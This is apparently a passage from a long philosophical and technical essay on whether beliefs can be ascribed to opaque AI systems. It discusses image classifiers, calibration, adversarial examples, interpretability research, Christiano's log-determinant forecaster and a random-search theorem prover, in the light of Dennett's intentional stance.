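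The network might detect the curve on the way to its answer, so "it detects a curve" and "it detects a dog" can both be true. Christiano accepts every reasonable ascription and doesn't need to choose between them, but someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier does, because a program that responds only to the curve will output "dog" for the scarf.

### Degrees of belief

Most classifiers output a probability for every label. A standard formula produces the probabilities from the scores:

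probability of a label = e^(its score / *T*) / (sum of e^(score / *T*) over all labels)

*T*, the "temperature", is normally 1. If a picture scores 4 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", and these are the only labels, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Reading 0.84 as the strength of the classifier's belief that the picture shows a dog is useful only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 pictures, about 900 of those labels should be correct, and luck would rarely take the count below 880 or above 920. A classifier that gets only 780 right is overconfident. A classifier can be calibrated without being able to recognize dogs. If one picture in ten shows a dog, a program that ignores the picture and gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 every time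 is perfectly calibrated.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were often badly overconfident, and that choosing a better value of *T* after training usually corrected most of this. In the example above, raising *T* to 2 lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.84 to 0.63. "Dog" still comes first, because changing *T* never changes the order of the labels. An engineer can therefore change the degrees of belief we ascribe to the classifier without changing its answers.

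The network still does nearly all the work of producing the improved confidence, although an engineer chose *T* by comparing the outputs with the correct labels. Christiano requires that an ascription not do the "hard work" itself. *T* contributes little, because it is one number, the same for every picture, and contains no information about dogs or wolves.

A more serious problem with reading the output as confidence that a dog is present is that the probabilities have to add up to 1, even when several labels fit. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran Google's Inception network on a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. It gave "electric guitar" 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Anyone who looks at the picture can be almost certain that it contains both a dog and a guitar, so 0.21 is far too low as a degree of belief that there is a Labrador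 in the scene, though it is sensible as an estimate of the chance that "Labrador" is the one label somebody gave the picture.

### No game to win

A chess player predicts an engine's moves from what the engine knows and its goal of winning. A classifier's goal is harder to identify. Zerilli considers a network that scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending, and admits that if its goal is to reproduce the responses in its training data, it wants to do what it does. He thinks the goal still helps us predict the network, just as a parole officer's beliefs about crime would not tell us what he will do next unless we also knew his job. But unlike the network, the officer could do something other than his job, such as favouring a friend.

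A person's belief can also lead to many different actions. Somebody who believes there is a dog in the garden may shut the gate or call the children in, depending on what he wants. The classifier only outputs probabilities, once per picture, so attributing to it the belief that there is a dog explains only the output "dog". The assumption of rationality that the chess player relied on therefore helps very little here.

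From the intentional stance, we can predict only that the classifier will recognise what a picture shows. This is usually right for ordinary photographs, but so is the design stance's prediction that the classifier will output the most likely label given its training pictures. For unusual pictures, the design stance often works better, provided that the person predicting knows what the training pictures were like. The classifier's makers know what they were like, even though they can't interpret the network.

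The classifier is harder to interpret than the chess program Dennett discussed in 1971, whose programmers could say what each part was for, yet ascribing beliefs to the classifier helps less with prediction. This counts against the idea that opacity alone makes the intentional stance useful. The stance would help more if the classifier's output controlled an action. If an engineer used it to operate a door that lets the dog in and keeps the fox out, we could predict that the door would stay shut for a dog the classifier "thought" was a fox. The belief would then affect more than the label, though it would arguably belong to the whole device.

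### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that relied on the wrong feature, to test whether people could spot the problem. They trained it on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a simple statistical formula that took its inputs from a layer of the neural network Inception. On 60 further pictures, it output "wolf" if there was snow or any other light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

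The researchers showed ten of the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing an explanation of each output.

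Ribeiro and colleagues produced the explanations with a method they called LIME. It hides different patches of a picture, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each patch contributed. For the husky in snow, the patches that contributed most were in the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
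| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study was small and had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students might have changed their minds anyway. But it seems unlikely that many would have thought of snow just from hearing the question again.

Zerilli calls this "a very pure case of intentional explanation". He says the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf, finds snow in the picture and concludes that it shows a wolf. But the classifier would also output "wolf" for a husky lying on a pale carpet, and we would not predict that from a belief about snow. The description "it outputs 'wolf' when the bottom of the picture is light" is just as short and predicts more of the classifier's outputs.

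### Pictures altered to fool a network

Far better classifiers than the snow one make mistakes that are harder to describe. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with a probability of 0.58. For each pixel, they calculated whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, then shifted it that way by an amount too small to see. The network labelled the new picture "gibbon" with a probability of 0.99, though a person would still see the same panda.

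If the network believed there was a gibbon in the scene, it formed that belief because of changes that have nothing to do with gibbons as we know them. The altered picture also doesn't look to us like the ones labelled "gibbon". An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) makes it less clear that the network simply made a mistake.

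Researchers altered pictures so that a network would assign each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each picture with that class. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. With ten classes, it classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The invisible patterns added to the pictures must therefore contain information about real cats, or the network could not have learned to recognise cats from them.

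When a network outputs "dog", it may be responding partly to a pattern that goes with dogs in ordinary photographs but that people can't see and have no word for. "It thinks that's a dog" is a good enough description for predicting its output on holiday snaps, but not on a picture that somebody has altered to exploit that pattern.

### Curves and dog heads

Christiano's curve was hypothetical, but researchers have found something very like it. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues described units in an Inception network that each respond most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues traced how later units build on earlier ones. Some units responded to dog heads facing left and others to those facing right, and both fed into units that responded to dog heads facing either way. It is fair to say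 that this network detects curves and dog heads before it outputs the name of a breed.

Researchers also found that the network spread information about cars across units that responded mainly to dogs. They call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has units, so that some units must represent more than one feature. Someone who saw one of these units become active could not tell from that alone whether the network had detected a dog or a car.

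To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used one to find curve detectors for orientations that the earlier work had missed. Stevens, Chao, Berger-Wolf and colleagues (2025) applied the method to more recent networks in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. Like the researchers who studied Leela, they altered the features they found to check that these affected the output.

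Superposition may also help explain the gibbon. When features share units, many tiny changes to a picture can add up to activity that normally signals something else. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In small networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed how easily altered pictures fooled the network, and that training a network to resist such pictures changed the amount of superposition. They also found the second effect in a standard image classifier.

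On their account, interference activated the network's "gibbon" feature, like a false alarm. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, the network responded to a pattern that real gibbons do tend to produce. Both accounts explain the same output, but only the first makes it natural to say that the network misread the picture. Each may be right about some pictures.

Many current systems answer questions about pictures instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, which gives them more ways to show what they have recognised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them with images. Each question had been answered wrongly by at least one earlier model. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all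 18. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these visual errors. When the researchers turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions and by 3 on vision questions.

The questions came in groups of four close variants. When one of the twelve best models got any question in a group wrong, it usually got only one wrong. Someone who assumed that a model could see how many mugs were on a table would therefore predict most of its answers correctly, but would have little idea which picture it would get wrong.

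Other tests suggest that the models share many of their blind spots. Before *HumanSightBench* (2026) added GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, all eight models it had tested failed the same 461 of its 2,876 items in all three runs. Counting was the worst category. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, found that when five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason.

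### Why trust a program nobody understands?

Christiano argues that the search selected a simple program because it worked on many examples, so we should expect the classifier's beliefs about a new image to be accurate, at least "in some respects". We can expect this without knowing how the program works, just as we can trust a thermometer that has always matched other thermometers.

Simplicity matters because a complicated program can pass by memorising the answers. Suppose the search covers every program that fits into 1,000 binary digits, of which there are 2^1000. A program that mislabels at least 5% of pictures has a chance of at most 0.95^20,000 of getting 20,000 randomly chosen ones all right. The chance that any of these bad programs gets through is therefore at most

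2^1000 × 0.95^20,000 ≈ 2^−480

which is negligible. With only 10,000 pictures, the same sum gives a number greater than 1 and so guarantees nothing. It guarantees nothing about most real networks either, because they contain far too many adjustable numbers. Developers instead keep some labelled pictures out of the training and count how many of those the network gets right.

Both methods assume that future pictures will be like the ones in the test. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a text classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It scored 94.0% on test messages from the same collection, but only 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects, where guessing would have scored 50%. It had relied on clues such as authors' names and message headers, which were useless elsewhere. A version with many of these clues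 removed scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the websites, so anyone who went by the track record alone would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the websites.

A classifier's good record directly supports ascribing to it the belief that people would label the picture "dog". The record supports ascribing the belief about the curve only if the network needs the curve to get the label right, and checking that requires looking inside the network.

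Christiano concludes that if we trust a classifier's methods because they have worked, a system that is supposed to be better informed can't dismiss them for being hard to understand. It has to grasp everything they imply about the picture. He worries more about opaque programs that "just work" than about programs people trust for a reason they can state, such as one whose proofs have to pass a proof checker.

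### Reasons for a machine's decision

A prisoner whom a network has rated high-risk wants to know why, even if the network has a good record. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons is often all he needs. When a council bans tall buildings, the councillors say they believe the ban will protect the local parks, and critics can argue with that without knowing what happened in the councillors' brains. Similarly, if a risk-scoring network "believes" that Hispanic heritage goes with crime, that is enough to challenge its decision in court, without knowing how its millions of numbers produced the score. Zerilli claims only that something in our interpretation of the network plays the role of a belief, not that the network literally has beliefs. The explanation has to be short enough to understand and accurate enough to predict what the network will do with other prisoners.

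He also argues that it is unfair to expect more of machines than of people, who often don't know the real causes of their decisions. Uwe Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving reasons changes what people do next. He cites experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. When they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. Similarly, a recruiter who says she turned someone down for lack of experience will be under pressure to hold the next applicant to the same standard.

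LIME has no such effect on the classifier it explains. If the network uses a prisoner's ethnicity but the explanation cites his age, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who observes that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be equal to the model, so any simpler explanation must be inaccurate somewhere.

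Zerilli can accept Rudin's point, since he allows explanations to be idealised as long as they track the system's behaviour. Peters's objection is harder for him to answer, because it undermines the comparison with people. The objection doesn't settle which kind of explanation predicts better, and Peters knew of no experiment that had compared them.

Will Bridewell (2022) complains in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* that people use words like "discover" and "understand" so loosely about AI that it is hard to see how little the words explain, and readers have to guess which of the usual implications apply. The snow classifier supports his point, because most people who were told that it believes snow indicates a wolf would assume that it could tell snow from a carpet.

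Zerilli allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would do just as well if it were equally brief and predictive. His examples of what a risk-scoring network might believe are rules, such as that an offender is high-risk if the offence is above a certain seriousness and the offender is above a certain age. A prisoner can dispute such a rule whether or not anyone calls it a belief.

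## A forecasting program that reasons like no person

*Towards formalizing universality* imagines a forecasting program that works with numbers nobody has labelled, unlike a rule about age and offences, which a prisoner can dispute because he knows what the words mean. When someone asks how likely the stock market is to rise today, the program fills in a square table of numbers, *A*, and outputs one of its entries. Of the many tables that satisfy its constraints, it picks the one with the largest log determinant, which is not how any person thinks about shares.

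Christiano supposes that this program, like an image classifier, came from a search for one that predicts well. He calls its method "alien reasoning" and asks whether a better-informed system could learn everything the program might be said to believe.

### Filling in the table

On the intended reading, each row and its matching column stand for the same proposition. Entry *A*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that propositions *i* and *j* are both true. The diagonal entry *A*(*j*, *j*) is therefore the probability that *j* is true.

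These probabilities have to be consistent with each other. If the context shows that *i* is true, then *i* and *j* are both true whenever *j* is, so *A*(*i*, *j*) must equal *A*(*j*, *j*). If *i* and *j* together imply *k*, then *A*(*i*, *j*) can't be greater than *A*(*i*, *k*).

The table must also be positive semidefinite. Suppose we give each row and its matching column the same weight, multiply every entry by the weights of its row and column, and add up the results. In a positive semidefinite table, no choice of weights makes the total negative. A table of real probabilities always meets this condition, because the total is then the average value of a square.

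Suppose three horses run a race only one can win, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.5. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but the three add up to more than 1. If a proposition known to be true has weight 1 and each horse's victory has weight −1, the total should equal the average of (1 − number of winners)², which can't be negative. The table gives 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the program would reject it.

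### Two small cases

The determinant is a single number calculated from a square table. For a table with two rows, it is the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two entries. It is zero if one row duplicates another. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which table has the largest determinant, because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

Let the first proposition be "the market is open today", which we know to be true, and the second "the market will rise today", with probability *p*. (Christiano puts the forecast first, but the order doesn't affect the determinant.)

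| | Open | Rises |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| **Open** | 1 | *p* |
| **Rises** | *p* | *p* |

The determinant is

1 × *p* − *p* × *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)²

The square can't be negative, so the determinant is largest when *p* = 1/2. With no information about which way the market will go, the program forecasts 50%.

Another statement, "the market will not fall today", has probability *q*. If the market rises, it doesn't fall, so both statements are true with probability *p*.

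| | Open | Rises | Doesn't fall |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| **Open** | 1 | *p* | *q* |
| **Rises** | *p* | *p* | *p* |
| **Doesn't fall** | *q* | *p* | *q* |

To find the determinant of three rows, we multiply each entry in the top row by the determinant of the four entries outside its row and column, then subtract the second result from the first and add the third:

1(*pq* − *p*²) − *p*(*pq* − *pq*) + *q*(*p*² − *pq*) = *p*(*q* − *p*)(1 − *q*)

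The factors are the probabilities that the market rises, stays exactly level and falls, so they add up to 1. If two of them differed, replacing both with their average would keep the sum the same and increase the product. The product is therefore largest when all three are 1/3, which makes *p* = 1/3 and *q* = 2/3. The program gives equal probability to the three possible combinations of truth and falsehood.

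The forecast of a rise has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, though the program has received no new information about the market. If we had instead added "the market will rise by more than 1%", the same calculation would have raised the forecast to 2/3. A human forecaster would know that the market hardly ever ends the day exactly level. The program will forecast well only if its propositions and constraints happen to suit the subject, and its track record is the main reason to think they do.

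The program also doesn't always weight the possibilities equally. Suppose the first two of three open propositions together imply the third. This rules out one of the eight combinations. Equal weight on the other seven would make the propositions' probabilities 3/7, 3/7 and 4/7, but the program gives each of them 1/2. Without the rule, it would treat them as three independent coin tosses, with a probability of 1/4 that both propositions in any given pair are true. That table already satisfies the constraint, since 1/4 is not greater than 1/4, so the rule changes nothing.

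### Why such a method might work

The log determinant is a rough substitute for entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possibilities. Maximising entropy is a well-known way to avoid assuming more than the evidence supports, but calculating entropy exactly is usually impractical when many propositions are linked. Wainwright and Jordan, in *Semidefinite relaxations for approximate inference on graphs with cycles*, used a log determinant to put an upper limit on entropy, and built a working method for estimating probabilities from that limit.

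The test problems had 16 linked yes-or-no variables, few enough that the right answers could be calculated. Across twelve kinds of problem, the program's median error was between 0.01 and 0.041. A standard method called sum-product did slightly better on three kinds, but on others its median error was above 0.4.

Christiano chose his example partly because an argument of this sort exists, but he doesn't think a better-informed system could rely on finding one. The argument might be much harder to find than the program, or much longer, and other methods might work well without any argument people could understand. The system would then have to judge the program by its record, as with the image classifier.

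A table can meet all the conditions above and still not match any real set of probabilities. Take three propositions, each with probability 0.5, and let each pair be true together with probability 0.15. Any two then agree (both true or both false) with probability 0.3, so the probabilities of agreement for the three pairs add up to 0.9. But with three propositions and two truth values, at least one pair must always agree, so the sum can't be less than 1. The table is nevertheless positive semidefinite. Wainwright and Jordan give further constraints that would exclude it, but the number needed for a complete check grows rapidly with the number of propositions.

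Such numbers may still be degrees of belief, since people also have beliefs whose inconsistency they can't detect. *A different type of pseudo* (2015), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, considers a logical formula with exactly one solution. The formula settles whether a particular variable is true, but an observer who can't find the solution might reasonably be 60% confident that the variable is true. The post describes "pseudo-distributions", which give numbers like this and pass every consistency check that a limited observer can make, even though some of the underlying "probabilities" are negative.

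Christiano had worked on this problem himself. According to *New report* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he proposed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and relaxes the consistency requirement to suit a reasoner with limited resources.

### Which row is about what?

The program's output of 1/3 is a belief about the market only if we know that the row is about the market. Suppose we relabel the three rows "somebody drew a card from a full pack", "the card is a heart" and "the card is red". All the constraints still hold, because every heart is red. But the numbers now represent the beliefs that a heart has a probability of 1/3 and a red card 2/3, when the right answers are 1/4 and 1/2. The same table could be a sensible forecast or a mistake about cards, depending on which proposition each row stands for.

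The program is an uninterpreted mechanism, and this kind of opacity makes the intentional stance harder to apply. Without a mapping, an observer can't ascribe any beliefs to the program beyond the forecast it outputs. The observer can still predict that forecast exactly from the design stance, because a computer can efficiently find the best table.

The forecast has an agreed meaning because people compare it with what the market does. Nobody checks the other entries this way. Christiano thinks that a system that reasons by Bayes's rule would easily learn that the forecasts are good, and that the hard part would be interpreting the rest of the table and deciding whether to trust it.

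He suggests that the system search possible mappings for one that explains the constraints. Suppose the table has 50 rows and there are 1,000 constraints, each mentioning three rows. Listing the constraints takes about 17,000 binary digits. Specifying a mapping that assigns each row a proposition from a catalogue of a million takes about 1,000. If the constraints then follow from facts the system already knows, such as that a rising market isn't falling, the mapping explains them in far fewer digits than the list. Bayesian reasoners usually give simpler explanations a higher prior probability, so this would be evidence for the mapping. The method wouldn't work for our three-row table, which has too few constraints for a mapping to shorten their description.

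The system also has to explain why the forecasts are good. It could conclude that maximising the log determinant under this mapping happens to produce good forecasts, or that tables with higher log determinants under this mapping tend to describe the real world. Christiano prefers the second explanation because it accounts for both the constraints and the accuracy of the forecasts, and because it also gives the system a reason to rely on the other entries. He hopes this explanation would be simpler exactly when we would trust the table, but he calls the whole discussion "pretty speculative".

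Researchers have begun to automate this kind of search for real networks. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one program to compress a network's activity into a short list of concepts, and another to answer questions about the network using only that list. The training rewarded accurate predictions of the network's behavior.

### Mappings that do too much

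The commenter who accused Christiano of "prescribing beliefs" could argue that an interpreter who is free to choose the mapping can make the table mean almost anything. Research on neural networks shows that this risk is real.

A network can be trained to take two pairs of objects and classify whether both pairs match or both don't, as opposed to only one matching. One way to do this is to compare the objects in each pair, then compare the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes earlier work that found these steps in a trained network. A rotation that mixed the units' activity in fixed proportions revealed the comparison for each pair, although no group of units corresponded to either one. When researchers replaced the activity for one comparison with activity from another input, the network's answer generally changed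 as it would if the network used the two-step method.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with a far more flexible mapping, itself a neural network. This mapping predicted the effect of the replacements more than 80% of the time even when the network under study was untrained and had random settings. With untrained language models and a different task, it reached 100%. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network that performs a task to any method of performing it.

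The untrained networks can't have been using the two-step method, so the mapping must have supplied it. This breaks Christiano's rule that an ascription must not do the difficult computation itself. It also suggests applying the rule by trying the same kind of mapping on a system that knows nothing, and distrusting the mapping if it yields beliefs there too.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict sequences of letters from a source that switched between three hidden states. After each letter, an ideal observer could use Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each state. A simple linear formula gave these probabilities from 64 numbers inside the network, and a formula fitted to 20% of the inputs worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the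 best formula gave nearly the same answer every time, which showed that the information about the states came from the network rather than the formula.

In another experiment, the network kept some beliefs about the hidden states distinct even when they led to the same prediction for the next symbol. A system trained only to forecast can evidently contain more information than its forecasts reveal, as Christiano supposes his table does. But Shai and colleagues had designed the source and knew what to look for, whereas Christiano's system would have to infer what the rows were about.

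Consistency alone can't show what a row represents. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, may satisfy the same logical constraints as truth. A row that seems to be about whether the market will rise might instead be about whether most analysts expect it to. They also report that a method for reading a language model's beliefs was right more than 80% of the time on simple facts, but only 40% to 60% once sentences containing "not" were added.

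Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information about something, that the system use this information, and that the representation could be wrong. Our "doesn't fall" row meets the second condition, since removing it changes the forecast. It meets the third only if the interpreter fixes the mapping from numbers to propositions in advance and tests it on days he hasn't seen. If he waits until the market closes, he can always pick a proposition that makes the number look right.

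### Alice and Bob in a room of atoms

Christiano's program simulates Alice and Bob's room atom by atom and uses the result to answer questions. A system that knows physics can check that the simulation follows the right laws. The program's numbers are easier to interpret than the forecaster's because they describe atoms, but none of them describes Alice or Bob.

Christiano proposes to connect the two levels with "bridging" hypotheses. One such hypothesis might identify a certain cluster of atoms as Alice and certain vibrations in the air as her speech. If we know that Alice left at noon, and the cluster passed through the doorway at noon, that supports the hypothesis. If the cluster splits in half and the halves drift through opposite walls, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

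He hopes that finding the bridge between atoms and people won't be much harder than finding the physics, because a simulation that explains facts about people must already encode part of it. For instance, a program that correctly answers whether Alice will leave needs some way to tell from the atoms whether she has left, but not what she was thinking.

This program is hard to predict because of the amount of calculation involved. The air in a small room alone contains more than 10^26 molecules. But suppose an observer knows that Alice wants cake and that she believes there is some in the cupboard, although Bob has eaten it. He can predict that she will open the cupboard, and therefore that the program will answer "yes" if asked whether she will. He has predicted the program's output by taking the intentional stance toward Alice, without treating the program as an agent. When he infers beliefs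 from the atoms, he must also distinguish Alice's from the program's. Alice believes there is cake in the cupboard, but the program, if it believes anything about the cupboard, believes it is empty.

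## A theorem prover that searches at random

The forecaster's table and the simulated room were hard to interpret because their numbers came without labels. A theorem prover works with sentences, so anyone who knows the language can read its conclusions. The prover that somebody proposed under *Towards formalizing universality*, one that searches through proofs at random, can be as simple as this:

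1. Start with a list of lines, the premises.
2. Pick a line at random, then pick again from the whole list. The same line can come up twice.
3. If the first line is some statement A and the second is "if A, then B", add B to the list, unless it is already there.
4. Go back to step 2.

Logicians call the rule in step 3 *modus ponens*. It is sound, meaning that it never leads from true lines to a false one.

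### Waiting for a two-step proof

Suppose the premises are P, P→Q and Q→R, where the arrow means "if ..., then ...". P could be "it is raining", Q "the pitch is wet" and R "the match is off". A person who accepts all three premises sees at once that the match is off.

Each draw is a pair of picks. Three lines make 3 × 3 = 9 equally likely ordered pairs, and only P followed by P→Q produces a new line, Q. The chance of getting Q is therefore 1/9 per draw, so it takes 9 draws on average. The list then has four lines, which make 16 pairs, and only Q followed by Q→R produces a new line, R. That takes another 16 draws on average, so the average total is 25.

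Individual runs vary a lot. After *n* draws, R is missing if Q has not appeared, or if Q appeared on some draw *k* and none of the *n* − *k* draws since then produced R:

chance that R is missing = (8/9)^*n* + sum over *k* from 1 to *n* of (1/9)(8/9)^(*k*−1) (15/16)^(*n*−*k*)

This simplifies to

(16/7)(15/16)^*n* − (9/7)(8/9)^*n*

and for *n* = 25 it gives

0.455 − 0.068 ≈ 0.39

R is still missing after 25 draws in about 39% of runs. It appears by the 21st draw in just over half of them, but about one run in twenty lacks it after 60. If we add 97 premises about other subjects, none of which combines with anything, the average wait rises to 100² + 101² = 20,201 draws.

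### What an observer can predict

The four steps are the whole program, and every line on the list is a readable sentence, so none of this uncertainty comes from a hidden mechanism. Still, nobody can say when R will appear, and in that respect the program's output is incalculable.

With a random prover, unlike a chess program, an observer can use a second computer to work out the picks in advance only if the random numbers come from a formula whose starting value he knows. He can't do this if the numbers come from decaying radium, as in the "randomizer" Dennett mentioned.

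An observer can easily tell that this program will eventually prove Q and R and nothing else, but such predictions become difficult with richer logics. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary statement of ordinary logic, which includes "all" and "some", has a proof. A random search with a complete set of rules will almost certainly find any given theorem if it runs forever. But if a statement hasn't appeared yet, the observer may have no way to tell whether it ever will.

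He can still predict that every line the program adds will follow from its premises, whichever pairs of lines it picks. The premises follow from themselves, and if two lines follow from the premises, so does any line the program derives from them by modus ponens.

One could make the same prediction from the intentional stance, by treating the program as a careful reasoner that asserts only what it has grounds for, but the prediction is reliable only because the rule is sound. If we replaced modus ponens with a rule that infers P from Q and P→Q, the program would conclude from a wet pitch that it is raining, even if somebody had left a sprinkler on. The program would be as short and as unpredictable as before, so the observer could discover the fault only by checking the rule. Once he has done that, the design stance gives him his prediction. The intentional stance would help only someone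 who couldn't check it and had to take another person's word that the program reasons well.

The intentional stance is misleading about the prover's timing. An agent that accepted the premises and wanted to know whether the match was off would combine the right lines straight away, so we would expect R on the second draw. That happens in only one run in 144. The observer could add that this agent chooses its thoughts at random, but that just describes step 2. The prover's timing meets Dennett's condition that other methods of prediction be impractical, but its picks are far from the best for any goal.

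### Believing what it has deduced

The obvious way to ascribe beliefs to this program is to say that it believes whatever is on its list. Christiano treats his own deduction program the same way, and by his standard the ascription is reasonable because the program did the deducing itself.

Ascribing the belief adds nothing to our ability to predict the program. We learn from "It believes that the pitch is wet" that Q can serve as a premise in later steps, but we already knew that from step 3. The program meets the reader's request for a transparent program with a meaningful belief if "meaningful" requires only that the program did the work, but not if the belief must also help with prediction.

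We also expect beliefs to be open to revision, but the program has no step that removes a line. If somebody adds "the match is not off" to the premises, the program will in time list both that and R, and carry on. A person who noticed the contradiction would start to doubt one of the premises.

A set of beliefs is closed under logic if it contains everything that follows from its members. The program's list is never closed. Q and Q→R are both on the list for an average of 16 draws before the program adds R. The program never adds P→R, which follows from the premises but can't be derived from these lines by modus ponens.

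In 1971 Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs to something doesn't help us predict its behavior unless we also suppose that it believes what follows from them. We expect a mouse to avoid a cat on its left because we assume that it can infer "I had better not go left" from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left." If it might not make that inference, we can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid. The random prover supports his point, since an observer who knows that it "believes" Q and Q→R can give only a 1/16 chance that it will reach R on the next draw.

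Dennett immediately softened the demand, because no actual system is perfectly rational. If a creature used modus ponens only for some subjects, we could credit it with a separate rule for each of those subjects. We can also replace some rules with beliefs, because a rule that takes A to B does the same job as a belief that if A then B. But Dennett, following Lewis Carroll, noted that beliefs can't replace every rule. If we deleted step 3 from the prover and added the line "if P and P→Q, then Q" to its list, the line would stay there unused, because no remaining step would act on it.

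These repairs don't help much here. Whether the prover applies modus ponens to a particular pair depends on chance rather than on the subject matter, so no revised set of rules captures its lapses. Dennett's last resort for such a system is the design stance, which we already used when we first described this program.

Adding every logical consequence to the list of beliefs would also break Christiano's rule against doing the hard work while ascribing beliefs. Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2, follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. A program that held those axioms would therefore believe the theorem before making a single deduction, but only because the person ascribing the belief had relied on somebody else's proof.

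### Models of limited reasoners

Logicians have tried to describe believers that miss some consequences of their beliefs, but not arbitrarily. Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds, from implicit beliefs, which would have to be true if the explicit ones were. Only implicit belief is closed under logic. To keep explicit belief weaker, Levesque allowed for impossible situations in which Q is both true and false. In such a situation Q→R, read as "not Q, or R", is true because Q is false, even if R isn't true. An agent can therefore explicitly believe Q and Q→R but not R.

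In *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986), Kurt Konolige gave each agent a set of basic beliefs and its own rules of inference, which might be too weak to derive every consequence of those beliefs. The agent believes everything it can derive with its rules.

The table applies these models to the moment when Q has just joined the list. S is an unrelated statement, and "Konolige" means his model with modus ponens as the only rule.

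| Statement | On the list? | Levesque, explicit | Levesque, implicit | Konolige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| P→R | No | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| P or S | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither model matches the list exactly. Levesque's agent automatically believes "P or S", because any situation that makes P true also makes "P or S" true. Konolige's model gets the permanent gaps right but includes R among the program's beliefs before the program has drawn the right pair. It describes what the program will believe once it has finished, but we are interested in how long that takes.

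In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016) presented an algorithm that gives statements probabilities before it has proved or refuted them, and revises these as it calculates. They treated the probabilities as prices and required that no trader using an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. As a result, if there is an efficient way to generate a series of theorems, the algorithm learns to give them probabilities close to 1, even when finding their proofs would take far longer. The algorithm is much too slow to use, but it shows what it could mean to have a reasonable opinion about an unproved statement.

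The random prover has no such opinions. Until R appears, the program treats R and its negation the same way. The 61% chance that R has appeared after 25 draws is the observer's degree of belief about the program. He has no doubt about R itself, given the premises, because he can deduce it in his head.

### Trust without a track record

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that trusting an automated mathematician, unlike trusting an image classifier, doesn't require a track record. If he wrote a program that looks for proofs and keeps those that pass a proof checker, he would expect its theorems to be correct because the checker accepts only valid proofs. He would still do some testing, mainly to catch mistakes in the code or in his own reasoning.

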